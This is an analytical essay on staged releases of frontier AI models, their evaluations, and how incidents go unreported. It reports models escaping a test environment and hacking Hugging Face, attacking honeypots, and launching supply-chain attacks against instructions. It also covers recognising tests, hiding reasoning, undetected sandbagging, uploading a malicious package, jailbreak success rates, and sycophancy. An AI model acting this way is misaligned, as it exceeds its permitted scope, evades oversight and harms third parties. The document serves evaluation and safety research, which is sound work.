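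Anthropic concluded that the industry needs a common scale for jailbreaks, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily others can obtain the technique. If the scale had existed in June, Anthropic and the government could have argued about a score, and outsiders could have compared it with the scores of other jailbreaks. Anthropic also opened a programme for security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and began creating a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock.

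### GPT-5.6 and the government's role

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6, a family of three models with Sol as the most capable. It gave the models to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June and released them to the public on 9 July.

OpenAI said it started with a limited preview because the US government asked for one. Descriptions of how much control the government had over the preview differ. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which sounds like notification. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the government had to clear customers first. They also relay OpenAI's description, in which the company shared names and the government gave feedback. If OpenAI would have dropped any customer the government disliked, feedback and approval differ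 little in practice. Neither account mentions a customer that the government turned down.

OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, and no order required it. But the government had forced a competitor to take its best models offline two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had reason to expect trouble if it refused. It called the preview a short-term step and objected to making this kind of government access process the "long-term default".

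Outside critics went further. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the government's actions a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described them as an informal licensing system with no consistent rules. Critics warned that without published criteria or a right of appeal, the government could favour one company over another. Anthropic had accepted in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted that power to be set out in a law with a transparent and fair procedure.

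The government has advantages as a judge of a release because it does not earn money from the launch and may know about threats that a company cannot see. But its approval is weak evidence for outsiders who do not know what the officials tested or what they would have rejected.

OpenAI's testing continued into the preview. Before 26 June, it had spent 700,000 GPU hours on automated attacks against its own model, equivalent to running one AI chip for about 80 years. Human testers were due to continue for two more weeks before launch, roughly the length of the preview. Even that much testing can miss a kind of attack that the program never tries. OpenAI also reported that Sol had not reached Critical, the top level of its risk scale. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol had found the beginnings of an exploit but had not produced a working one.

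Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that METR, an outside tester, caught Sol cheating on software tasks at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. METR was reassured that OpenAI seemed to be detecting such behaviour, but warned that future models might hide it better. OpenAI released Sol to the public despite the finding.

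Most of the reasons OpenAI gave in June explain why it restricted the model at first. It also said it expected general availability to follow in the coming weeks. Roytburg and Nolan report no result that the preview had to produce before OpenAI widened access. The preview may still have mattered, because OpenAI could have delayed the launch if the testers or partners had found something serious. However, outsiders did not know what would have counted as serious.

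### The voluntary pre-release process

OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 while the government was still working out a procedure for early access to new models. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order directing federal agencies to set up a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before a broader release. The framework did not exist yet on 26 June, and OpenAI described the phased rollout as a transitional arrangement. It said it was helping the administration develop a "repeatable process" for later models.

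In early July, the Center for AI Safety relayed a Financial Times report that the White House was speeding up its work on model approval. According to the report, CAISI and the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, would be crucial to setting and monitoring the standards. Anthropic had promised designated government partners early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards. It also promised to assign technical staff to work with the government's evaluators.

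By the end of September, the government had set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models, according to an AFP report in The Standard, and Google said it was taking part with Argon. Early access could let government evaluators attack the public version's safeguards before release. The restricted stages lacked this kind of testing, since defenders in a preview use the model for their work. Thirty days would also give evaluators more time than AISI's brief window with Fable 5, but that is the maximum, and a company that takes part voluntarily can presumably offer less.

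### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed its next major model, Astra, after an incident in July, when two of its models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test environment and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra was not involved. OpenAI still paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted one on 28 August.

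On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In the same post, OpenAI said it was releasing Astra because it believed the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

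This wording comes from OpenAI's own safety framework, so OpenAI was in effect stating that it had met its own rule. That claim has to be judged on the evidence. OpenAI reported that Astra refused more jailbreak attempts than GPT-5.6 Sol and stayed within its permitted scope more reliably. It had also added stricter limits for accounts it considers higher risk, and monitoring that can stop a task when the model appears to act without authorisation. Internal and external red teams had tested the safeguards. A new round of red teaming was still under way when OpenAI announced its conclusion, two days before the rollout began.

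The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to build a simulated environment to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran the tests without its production safeguards, so the figure does not show how often Sol did this in normal use. OpenAI did not yet have this test when it released Sol to the public on 9 July.

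OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September. It said in its launch post that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get access over the coming days. It had therefore announced the wider release before the first customers could report much, and its case for the safeguards predated their access. A gradual start still limits the damage if something goes badly wrong in the first hours, but a few days of use by selected customers would provide very little evidence about rare or slow harms.

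OpenAI was more cautious with advanced cyber work. It first gave access to a small group of alpha testers and planned to include users of Daybreak Blue later, but it did not publish a date or a test result for that step. Under the late-November rules, Blue access alone did not reduce Astra's refusals, contrary to what OpenAI had announced in September. OpenAI may have changed its plan because of something it learned from the alpha testers, or it may have reorganised its programme for other reasons.

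### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to selected cybersecurity partners in its Fairwind Program. These partners and Google's internal teams received a version without cyber guardrails. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google did not give a date for the public release, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

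Google said it was using the first stage to keep adjusting the model's guardrails with feedback from early testers, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*. Of the four releases, this is the clearest statement that a restricted stage would change the safeguards of the public version. Google did not say what the testers had told it or whether the guardrails became stricter or looser as a result.

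The source of the feedback also matters. The Fairwind defenders used a version without cyber guardrails, so they could tell Google what the model could do and therefore what the guardrails should stop. Only users of the guarded version could report how the guardrails worked in practice. Google may have had such testers. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* names the consultancy Deloitte, the legal information company LexisNexis, Ambience Healthcare and the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs as early customers. Their lawyers, consultants and scientists are more like the eventual users than a security team is, but they have no more reason than a security team to attack the safeguards.

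One defender, the security company Wiz, used Argon to find a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals around the world use. The vulnerability exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier frontier models had missed it. Google did not say whether anyone had fixed it. Like the 10,000 flaws from Project Glasswing, the finding is evidence of what the model can do for defenders. It also suggests what an attacker could do with the unguarded version.

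On 13 October, again after 13 days, Google released Argon to paying developers, businesses and subscribers. In September it had planned to begin with paying API customers and subscribers to AI Ultra, its most expensive plan, but it included subscribers to the cheaper AI Pro plan from the first day. It also opened the Fairwind Program to hundreds of additional partners that day. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers.

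Before the broad release, Google said that internal and external red teams had tested the model's safeguards against cyber misuse and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also said that monitors watch the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it. CoinGape's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities* adds that by October, Google had assessed biological misuse, cyber threats and unauthorised use of autonomous agents. Neither CNA nor CoinGape reports which result, if any, determined the release date.

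Google also had commercial reasons to move fast. CNA describes the launch as an attempt to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays. In September, Google had dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had promised for June. These pressures are a reason to want a release condition that Google had set before they built up, though they do not show that it released Argon too early.

### What the developers cited and what they left out

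In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI argued for wider access mainly by citing the strength of their safeguards, with tests and red teaming as evidence. In 2019, OpenAI had supported the release of the full GPT-2 by pointing to the lack of strong evidence of misuse. Anthropic did not cite an absence of incidents as a reason to widen access in its posts on Fable 5, nor did OpenAI in its September post on Astra. Roytburg and Nolan do not attribute that reason to OpenAI for GPT-5.6, and neither Help Net Security nor CNA attributes it to Google for Argon. Anthropic came closest on 12 June, when it used the lack of disclosed harm to argue against the recall.

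This is an improvement, because a preview without incidents would have shown little. The restricted stages of GPT-5.6 and Argon lasted less than two weeks, and the defenders in Project Glasswing and Fairwind did not use the safeguards that the public would get. Even so, the absence of incidents may have influenced the decisions without appearing in the announcements. A company that learned of a serious break-in during a preview would probably have postponed the launch, as OpenAI did with Astra after the Hugging Face incident. If so, the companies that went ahead did so partly because they had not heard of one.

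None of the developers' statements or news reports on the four releases gives the number of tasks users carried out in the restricted stage, or the number of incidents and near misses they reported. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much each model was used in that stage, or whether there were no problems or some that the developer fixed or tolerated. The statements and reports also don't name the person who made the final decision, or anyone who could have vetoed it.

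Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to refine their safeguards after launch so that they interrupt legitimate work less often. Many users complain when a filter blocks a harmless request, but someone whose harmful request gets through has what they wanted and doesn't report it. A developer that adjusts its safeguards mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen them, unless red teams or monitoring provide evidence of the harmful requests that the filters miss.

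The table compares the four releases and Fable 5's return. "None reported" means that neither the developers' statements nor the news reports cited above mention one.

| Public release | Restricted stage | Tests | Outside testers | Use of feedback | Published exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 9 June | About two months, with an earlier model (Mythos Preview) | Cyber evaluations, automated attacks, bug bounty | UK AISI, US government, private red teams | Early customers commented on performance | Safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse" |
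| Fable 5's return, 1 July | 19 days offline; Mythos 5 back at some US organisations from 26 June | New classifier against the reported jailbreak | CAISI | Amazon's report led to the new classifier | None reported |
| GPT-5.6, 9 July | 13 days | Automated attacks, human red teaming, browser exploit tests | METR | None reported | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | A few days planned for general use; no fixed length for advanced cyber work | Jailbreak tests, simulated environments, red teaming | External red teams, unnamed | None reported before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
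| Gemini 4 Argon, 13 October | 13 days | Misuse and agent tests, red teaming | External red teams, unnamed; US government had early access | Google adjusted the guardrails; details not reported | None reported |

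## What passing the evaluations shows

Anthropic and OpenAI based their case for wider access mainly on test results, so the strength of that case depends on what passing a test shows. An evaluation can measure what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. It also matters whether the developer tested the same model, safeguards and tools it is about to release.

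For example, the bank's letter-drafting assistant may be able to write a convincing letter that tricks customers into revealing their passwords, but may never do so in months of ordinary drafting. It may still write one for a clerk who claims to be preparing a course on fraud. And if the bank ran all its tests before switching to a new version, the results describe the old version, which nobody will be using.

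### What the model can do

A capability test gives the model a task and records whether it succeeds. Success is strong evidence that the model has the ability, provided it did not find the answer some other way. Failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with more time, better tools or clearer instructions. Drawing the best performance out of a model is called *elicitation*, and weak elicitation is the usual reason a capability test makes a model look safer than it is.

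AISI's hardest hacking test shows that a result can depend on how long the evaluator lets a model run. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra's median time as 42.6 hours, so an evaluator who stopped each of its runs after a day would have recorded a failure at least half the time.

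AISI described these results as minimum capabilities. A larger budget, a human helper or better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) could improve the results. But the test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The network had no human defenders, AISI had switched off one of the Windows protections, and a router error let the models skip a required step.

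A model can also succeed because it has seen the answers. ExploitBench tests whether a model can write exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found two previously unknown flaws, so OpenAI's conclusion that Astra was very capable did not depend on answers the model had already seen.

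Leaked items make a model look more dangerous than it is in a capability test, which is a fairly safe mistake before a release. Deliberate underperformance is worse because it hides an ability. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without the monitors detecting it, but tested this only by telling the model to underperform.

### What the model tends to do

To test whether a model tends to misbehave, evaluators put it in situations where it could and count how often it does. A low rate suggests that the model will rarely misbehave in similar situations. The rate may not hold in real use if the evaluators tried only a few kinds of situation, or if the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

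Evaluators can measure how often a model recognises that it might be in a test by reading its *chain of thought*, the text it writes for itself before it answers or acts. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, examined Astra in six simulated environments. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, the figure for Astra was 50.6%.

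In one of those environments, Astra falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about it in either direction, given the rates of recognition and the short testing period.

OpenAI tried to reduce the problem of models recognising tests by starting from real work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding tool, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra and Sol each continue it with simulated tools. A monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and flagged 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI left out every case in which either model had shown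 such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so recognition that the models put into words does not explain Astra's better result.

A model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. Astra tends to write shorter chains of thought than Sol and has more control over them. When OpenAI gave the models instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1%. The rates of test recognition are therefore probably minimums. Hiding the signs of a test is also difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent running in one of its isolated test environments had worked out the organisation's name and the identity of a human operator, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

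### How well the safeguards hold

A safeguard test measures how many attacks the safeguards stop. It supports a claim about those attacks and close variants. If the developer trained the model on the same attacks, the score will be too high and the release will look safer than it is.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. According to the system card, the prompts in fixed jailbreak sets like this one come from attacker programs that OpenAI had instructed to break GPT models, so older models are expected to do badly. Part of the gap between Astra and Sol may therefore come from the choice of prompts. Half of the prompts come from an attacker program that OpenAI did not use in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise one attacker's style.

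OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the models alone, without the product's outer classifiers, which would stop some of the 8.5% of test prompts that succeeded. The test prompts are also much harder than ordinary harmful requests, so we cannot use the 8.5% rate to estimate how many ordinary requests succeed.

Even a refusal rate measured on the finished product would not be a risk figure, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

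1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table applies this formula to the two refusal rates, with *p* = 0.085 for Astra and *p* = 0.41 for Sol.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, Astra | Chance of at least one success, Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 41% |
| 5 | 36% | 93% |
| 10 | 59% | 99.5% |
| 30 | 93% | over 99.9% |

On these assumptions, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to get past Astra and between two and three to get past Sol. Astra is an improvement on Sol, but an attacker could still get past either in an afternoon. To keep the chance of any success below 1% over 1,000 attempts, a model would have to refuse about 99.999% of them.

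Real attempts are not independent. Suppose that 8.5% of the prompts always work and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one prompt at random and sends it ten times still has an 8.5% chance of success, while one who sends ten different prompts has about a 59% chance. Attackers also learn from each refusal, which raises their chances, and they can share a prompt that works. The developer can respond by closing the account or making the model stricter with it. The formula shows how quickly small probabilities add up, but the true figure could be higher or lower.

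It is better to measure repeated attempts directly. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, did this for *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Astra also failed to refuse 8.5% of jailbreaks, but the match is a coincidence, since the prompt injection figure covers 15 attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 0.6% chance of success.

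AISI has also measured how long its testers need to find a universal jailbreak. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, although AISI could get past the safeguards of every system it tested. A measure in hours is easier to relate to a real attacker than a refusal rate is, but it can become outdated quickly. In February 2026, two months after the announcement, AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

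### Which version was tested

Which version of a model evaluators should test depends on what they want to learn. To measure what the model can do, they should remove its safeguards, since a refusal would otherwise look like a lack of ability. This also shows what an attacker could gain from a successful jailbreak. Evaluators who want to know whether the safeguards work need to test the exact version that users will get.

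Published results often come from a different version of the model than the one users get by default. OpenAI's early September charts of Astra's hacking ability showed the model with Daybreak Blue access, not with its default settings. After AISI published the Zero Energy results, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This is a good reason to doubt that every user can now do what the model did in the test, but it does not weaken the finding that the model has the ability.

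Small differences in settings can also affect test results. On 22 September, almost three weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health test because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. An exit condition should therefore name the version and settings to be tested, so that others can check whether they match the release.

### Astra's honeypot and supply-chain tests

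In OpenAI's tests, Astra stayed within its permitted scope far better than Sol, but AISI found the opposite in its own test. Both organizations used difficult hacking exercises and checked whether the models attacked systems outside the exercise.

OpenAI's test, developed after the Hugging Face incident, used a *honeypot*, a target planted to see whether someone attacks it. OpenAI took the hardest problems from the hacking benchmark ExploitGym and hid a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test infrastructure, where a model could get it by breaking into a system it was not supposed to attack. According to the system card, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting (56% in OpenAI's post two days earlier). Astra never mounted a substantial attack, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

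*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's test for supply-chain attacks, in which someone slips malicious code into software that the real target uses. AISI wrote 100 scenarios in which a model had already failed at a hacking challenge many times and could apparently reach the internet. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could see or touch, so it could not harm anyone. AISI ran each scenario five times and counted a run as a complete attack if the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source project.

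| | OpenAI's honeypot test | AISI's supply-chain test |
|---|---|---|
| Off-limits target | A service planted in the test infrastructure | Open-source projects on a simulated internet |
| Stated limits | None for the honeypot; the model should infer them | Permitted networks listed; internet not mentioned |
| Cyber safeguards | Not active | Not active |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

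The exact percentages in the last column come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI also tested GPT-5.5 on a smaller set of scenarios and saw no complete attacks.

The two rankings are compatible, because a model can avoid one kind of misconduct and still engage in another. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during Astra's training, though it says it did not create training tasks to match the honeypot. Astra may have learned to leave test infrastructure alone but not strangers' software. AISI had based its scenarios partly on an incident in its own testing in July. It reported that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and Sol took the other two.

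A LessWrong forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that OpenAI's results fit a "whack-a-mole" approach that removes known failures but not the underlying problem. That would explain the opposite rankings. But the post also relies on a claim that the monitor's less serious flags in the Codex simulation were about as common for Astra as for Sol. The system card gives 13.62% for Astra and 19.46% for Sol, so the improvement was broader than the post suggests.

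The models' skill probably affected the rates too. A supply-chain attack takes many steps, and a model that gets stuck early will complete few attacks, whatever it was trying to do. Souly and colleagues note that models sometimes ran out of budget while trying to create a fake account. Some of Sol's low rate may reflect weaker ability. The honeypot was much easier to attack, similar in difficulty to some of the simpler ExploitGym problems.

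The models also differed in how they dealt with unclear permission. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, it asked the operator for permission at least once in 82% of runs. Sol never asked. Asking is usually a good habit, but Astra always received the same automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval.

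AISI made the instructions clearer by adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the same ten scenarios, and complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The headline "despite being told not to" fits those four runs better than it fits the 29.2%, which comes from runs without the added sentence. The remaining rate of about 8% is still high for an attack that the instructions ruled out.

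Astra may have attacked more often in AISI's test because it recognised that it was being tested. It often discussed whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking. If it attacked only because it correctly believed that nobody could be hurt, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. Two observations count against this explanation. Astra also attacked targets that it had described as probably real. An earlier, less realistic version of the test, included in OpenAI's system card, found the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%). The rate rose after AISI made the simulation more realistic, but it should have fallen if test recognition explained the attacks. This comparison is rough because AISI also changed other parts of the test.

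The two tests together support the decision to release Astra less strongly than the honeypot result alone seemed to, because a rate of zero in one kind of hacking exercise did not carry over to a fairly similar one. On 9 September, six days after launch, OpenAI added a caveat to the system card that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

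Both tests also ran without active cyber safeguards, so neither measured how often the released product would attack anyone. Souly and colleagues think the safeguards would probably have blocked much of what they saw. Rerunning AISI's scenarios with the classifiers and monitoring switched on would show how much they block. Nobody has published such a measurement, so the case for release depends on safeguards whose effect on this behaviour is not publicly known.

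### How much time and access outside evaluators get

Outside evaluators can find problems that a developer's own tests miss, as AISI did with Astra, but they need time and access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators' time with a model before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days. Apollo and AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators mostly have to run existing tests and can do little to fix a test that goes wrong or follow up an odd result.

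Apollo had three days with Astra, including two with high-volume access to a version whose chain of thought it could read. It had no such access for Sol, so it compared Astra's rate of test recognition with GPT-5.5's. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the system card. AISI's full report appeared on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began, so OpenAI made its decision with only the early results.

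Some evaluators got access to model versions the public never sees. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version of Astra trained not to refuse, as well as two versions with safeguards. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular credited OpenAI with allowing a thorough evaluation.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. *Black-box* access lets evaluators send requests and read the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. *Grey-box* access also lets them see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. *White-box* access lets them examine everything inside the model and train it further. Most outside evaluators get only black-box access. AISI's access to Astra, with the full chain of thought and no classifiers, would still count as black-box.

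Evaluators with deeper access to a model are less likely to miss a dangerous ability, because they can look for it inside the model or train the model to reveal it. But they could also leak trade secrets or details of the safeguards, and the developer's staff have to spend time supporting their work. Charnock and colleagues think that confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and tools that let evaluators examine a model without copying it can keep these risks manageable.

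One suggestion is that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, but that white-box access may suit a release that depends on the evaluation's results. By that standard, a model like Astra would qualify for white-box access. The European Union's code of practice requires only "appropriate" access, without specifying what that means in practice.

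## What incident reports catch and what they miss

Evaluations cover only the situations that testers thought of and had time to test. Users run into others, and a developer that hears about the resulting problems can fix them before it widens access. Barrett and colleagues list public incident reports and feedback from outsiders among the data developers should use to estimate how likely and how severe a harm would be. Such an estimate will be too low if most incidents go unreported.

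### From an incident to a usable report

For an incident to reach the people who decide on promotion, someone has to notice it, recognise it as a fault and report it. The developer then has to link the report to the model and pass it on. The *detection probability*, written *d*, is the chance that all of this happens.

Suppose the bank's assistant produces 1,000 letters that each contain another customer's account number. Of the recipients, 40% (400 people) read closely enough to notice an unfamiliar number. Half of those (200 people) realise that it belongs to someone else, while the rest take it for a reference number. A quarter of the 200 tell the bank, which therefore receives 50 reports. If the bank traces every report to the assistant and tells the person in charge of promotion, then:

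*d* = 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5%

A manager who assumed the 50 reports covered every incident would underestimate the number of incidents by a factor of 20. The percentages are invented, but any such chain loses incidents quickly because each step receives only the incidents that passed the one before.

This also limits what the bank can gain by improving a single step. If it made reporting so easy that everyone who recognised the fault reported it, *d* would rise only to 20%, because four in five incidents would still be lost at earlier steps. If every recipient noticed the number but nothing else changed, *d* would be 12.5%. Perfecting two of the three steps would raise *d* to 50% at most.

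The bank can also lose all 50 reports after they arrive. If the complaints desk files them as clerks' typing errors, nobody connects them with the assistant and *d* is zero. Something similar happened in a 2026 test, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the registry's security systems recognised the package as harmful and removed it after about an hour. Anthropic only found out that its model was responsible when it reviewed its test records in July.

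Staff can also receive a warning and misjudge it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided the evaluation did not need to stop. An internal team had seen an agent using the board a month earlier. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July.

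A single figure for *d* can mislead, because some defects are much easier to notice and report than others. Suppose half of all incidents are obvious errors with a *d* of 9.9%, and the other half are harms to strangers with a *d* of 0.1%. The average is still 5%, but 99% of the reports will be about errors. A month without reports would be some evidence that obvious errors are rare, but almost no evidence that harms to strangers are rare.

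### Defects that users are badly placed to report

Most feedback channels are for the model's users. The table lists six problems that users will often fail to report, with invented examples. An *agent* here is a model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task with many steps.

| Problem | Example | Why no report comes |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible errors | A model cites a tax rule that parliament has repealed | The user asked because she didn't know the rule |
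| Behaviour the user likes | A model praises a poor business plan | The user is pleased |
| Harm to third parties | A landlord's screening assistant marks down applicants from one district | The landlord sees a good shortlist, and the applicants don't know a model was involved |
| The user's own misuse | A fraudster gets convincing letters for a scam | A report would cost him his access |
| Delayed harm | A model writes code with a security hole that someone exploits a year later | By then, nobody remembers who or what wrote the code |
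| Actions the agent misdescribes | An agent deletes a backup and writes that it has removed temporary files | The user reads only the agent's summary |

Choosing early users carefully can help with some of these. A tax adviser would catch the repealed rule, so a preview for professionals may produce better reports of plausible errors than a public launch would. But an expert who reads only the agent's summary has no advantage over other users. Someone would have to compare the summary with a record of what the agent did.

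Harm to third parties is hard to report because the injured person has no account and no feedback button. She may not know which company's model was involved, or that one was involved at all. A developer could publish an address for complaints from non-users, but this would mostly help people who already suspect a model.

Developers often stage a release because they are concerned about misuse and harm to people other than the user. But users mainly report refusals and other inconveniences, so a developer can receive thousands of reports during a preview and still learn almost nothing about those harms.

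### GPT-4o in April 2025

In 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the most widely used model in ChatGPT, introduced *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter and agree with the user whether or not this is warranted. Users' approval had helped the defect get through OpenAI's review, and their complaints then helped to remove it. OpenAI published two post-mortems within days.

OpenAI's later and more detailed report, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the defect arose. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI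 believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably amplified the shift.

OpenAI then reviewed the update, including with offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared questions without real users. Those results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not made that research part of the review. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

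In an *A/B test*, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of users on the old version. OpenAI looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which suggested that people liked the update. This test was in effect a narrow stage of release, which the update passed.

The only warning came from OpenAI's own expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch. None of them named sycophancy as a problem. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody could measure this unease, and the numbers from tests and users were favourable. OpenAI relied on the numbers and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

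The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that many users shared screenshots of the model's fawning answers. Willison (2025) had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. OpenAI monitored early usage, feedback and internal signals over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

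The same group of people thus gave OpenAI opposite signals within a short time. One likely reason is that a thumbs-up records only whether one person liked one answer, and someone who hears that his plan is brilliant may well like the answer. When he posts a screenshot, people whom the model has not flattered can judge it. They can also compare it with dozens of others and easily see a pattern that is hard to see in one conversation.

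The number of users probably mattered as well. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier post-mortem, mentions 500 million weekly ChatGPT users. If one in 100,000 of them complained publicly, there would be 5,000 complaints. At the same rate, a preview with 1,000 users would most likely produce none. A defect that the public exposes in a weekend can therefore go unreported in a small stage, even if users there encounter it just as often.

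The complaints may also have missed the worst part of the defect. OpenAI wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A person in distress whose model encourages a rash decision has less reason to post a screenshot than someone who receives comically absurd praise, and may not think that anything is wrong. OpenAI said that it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

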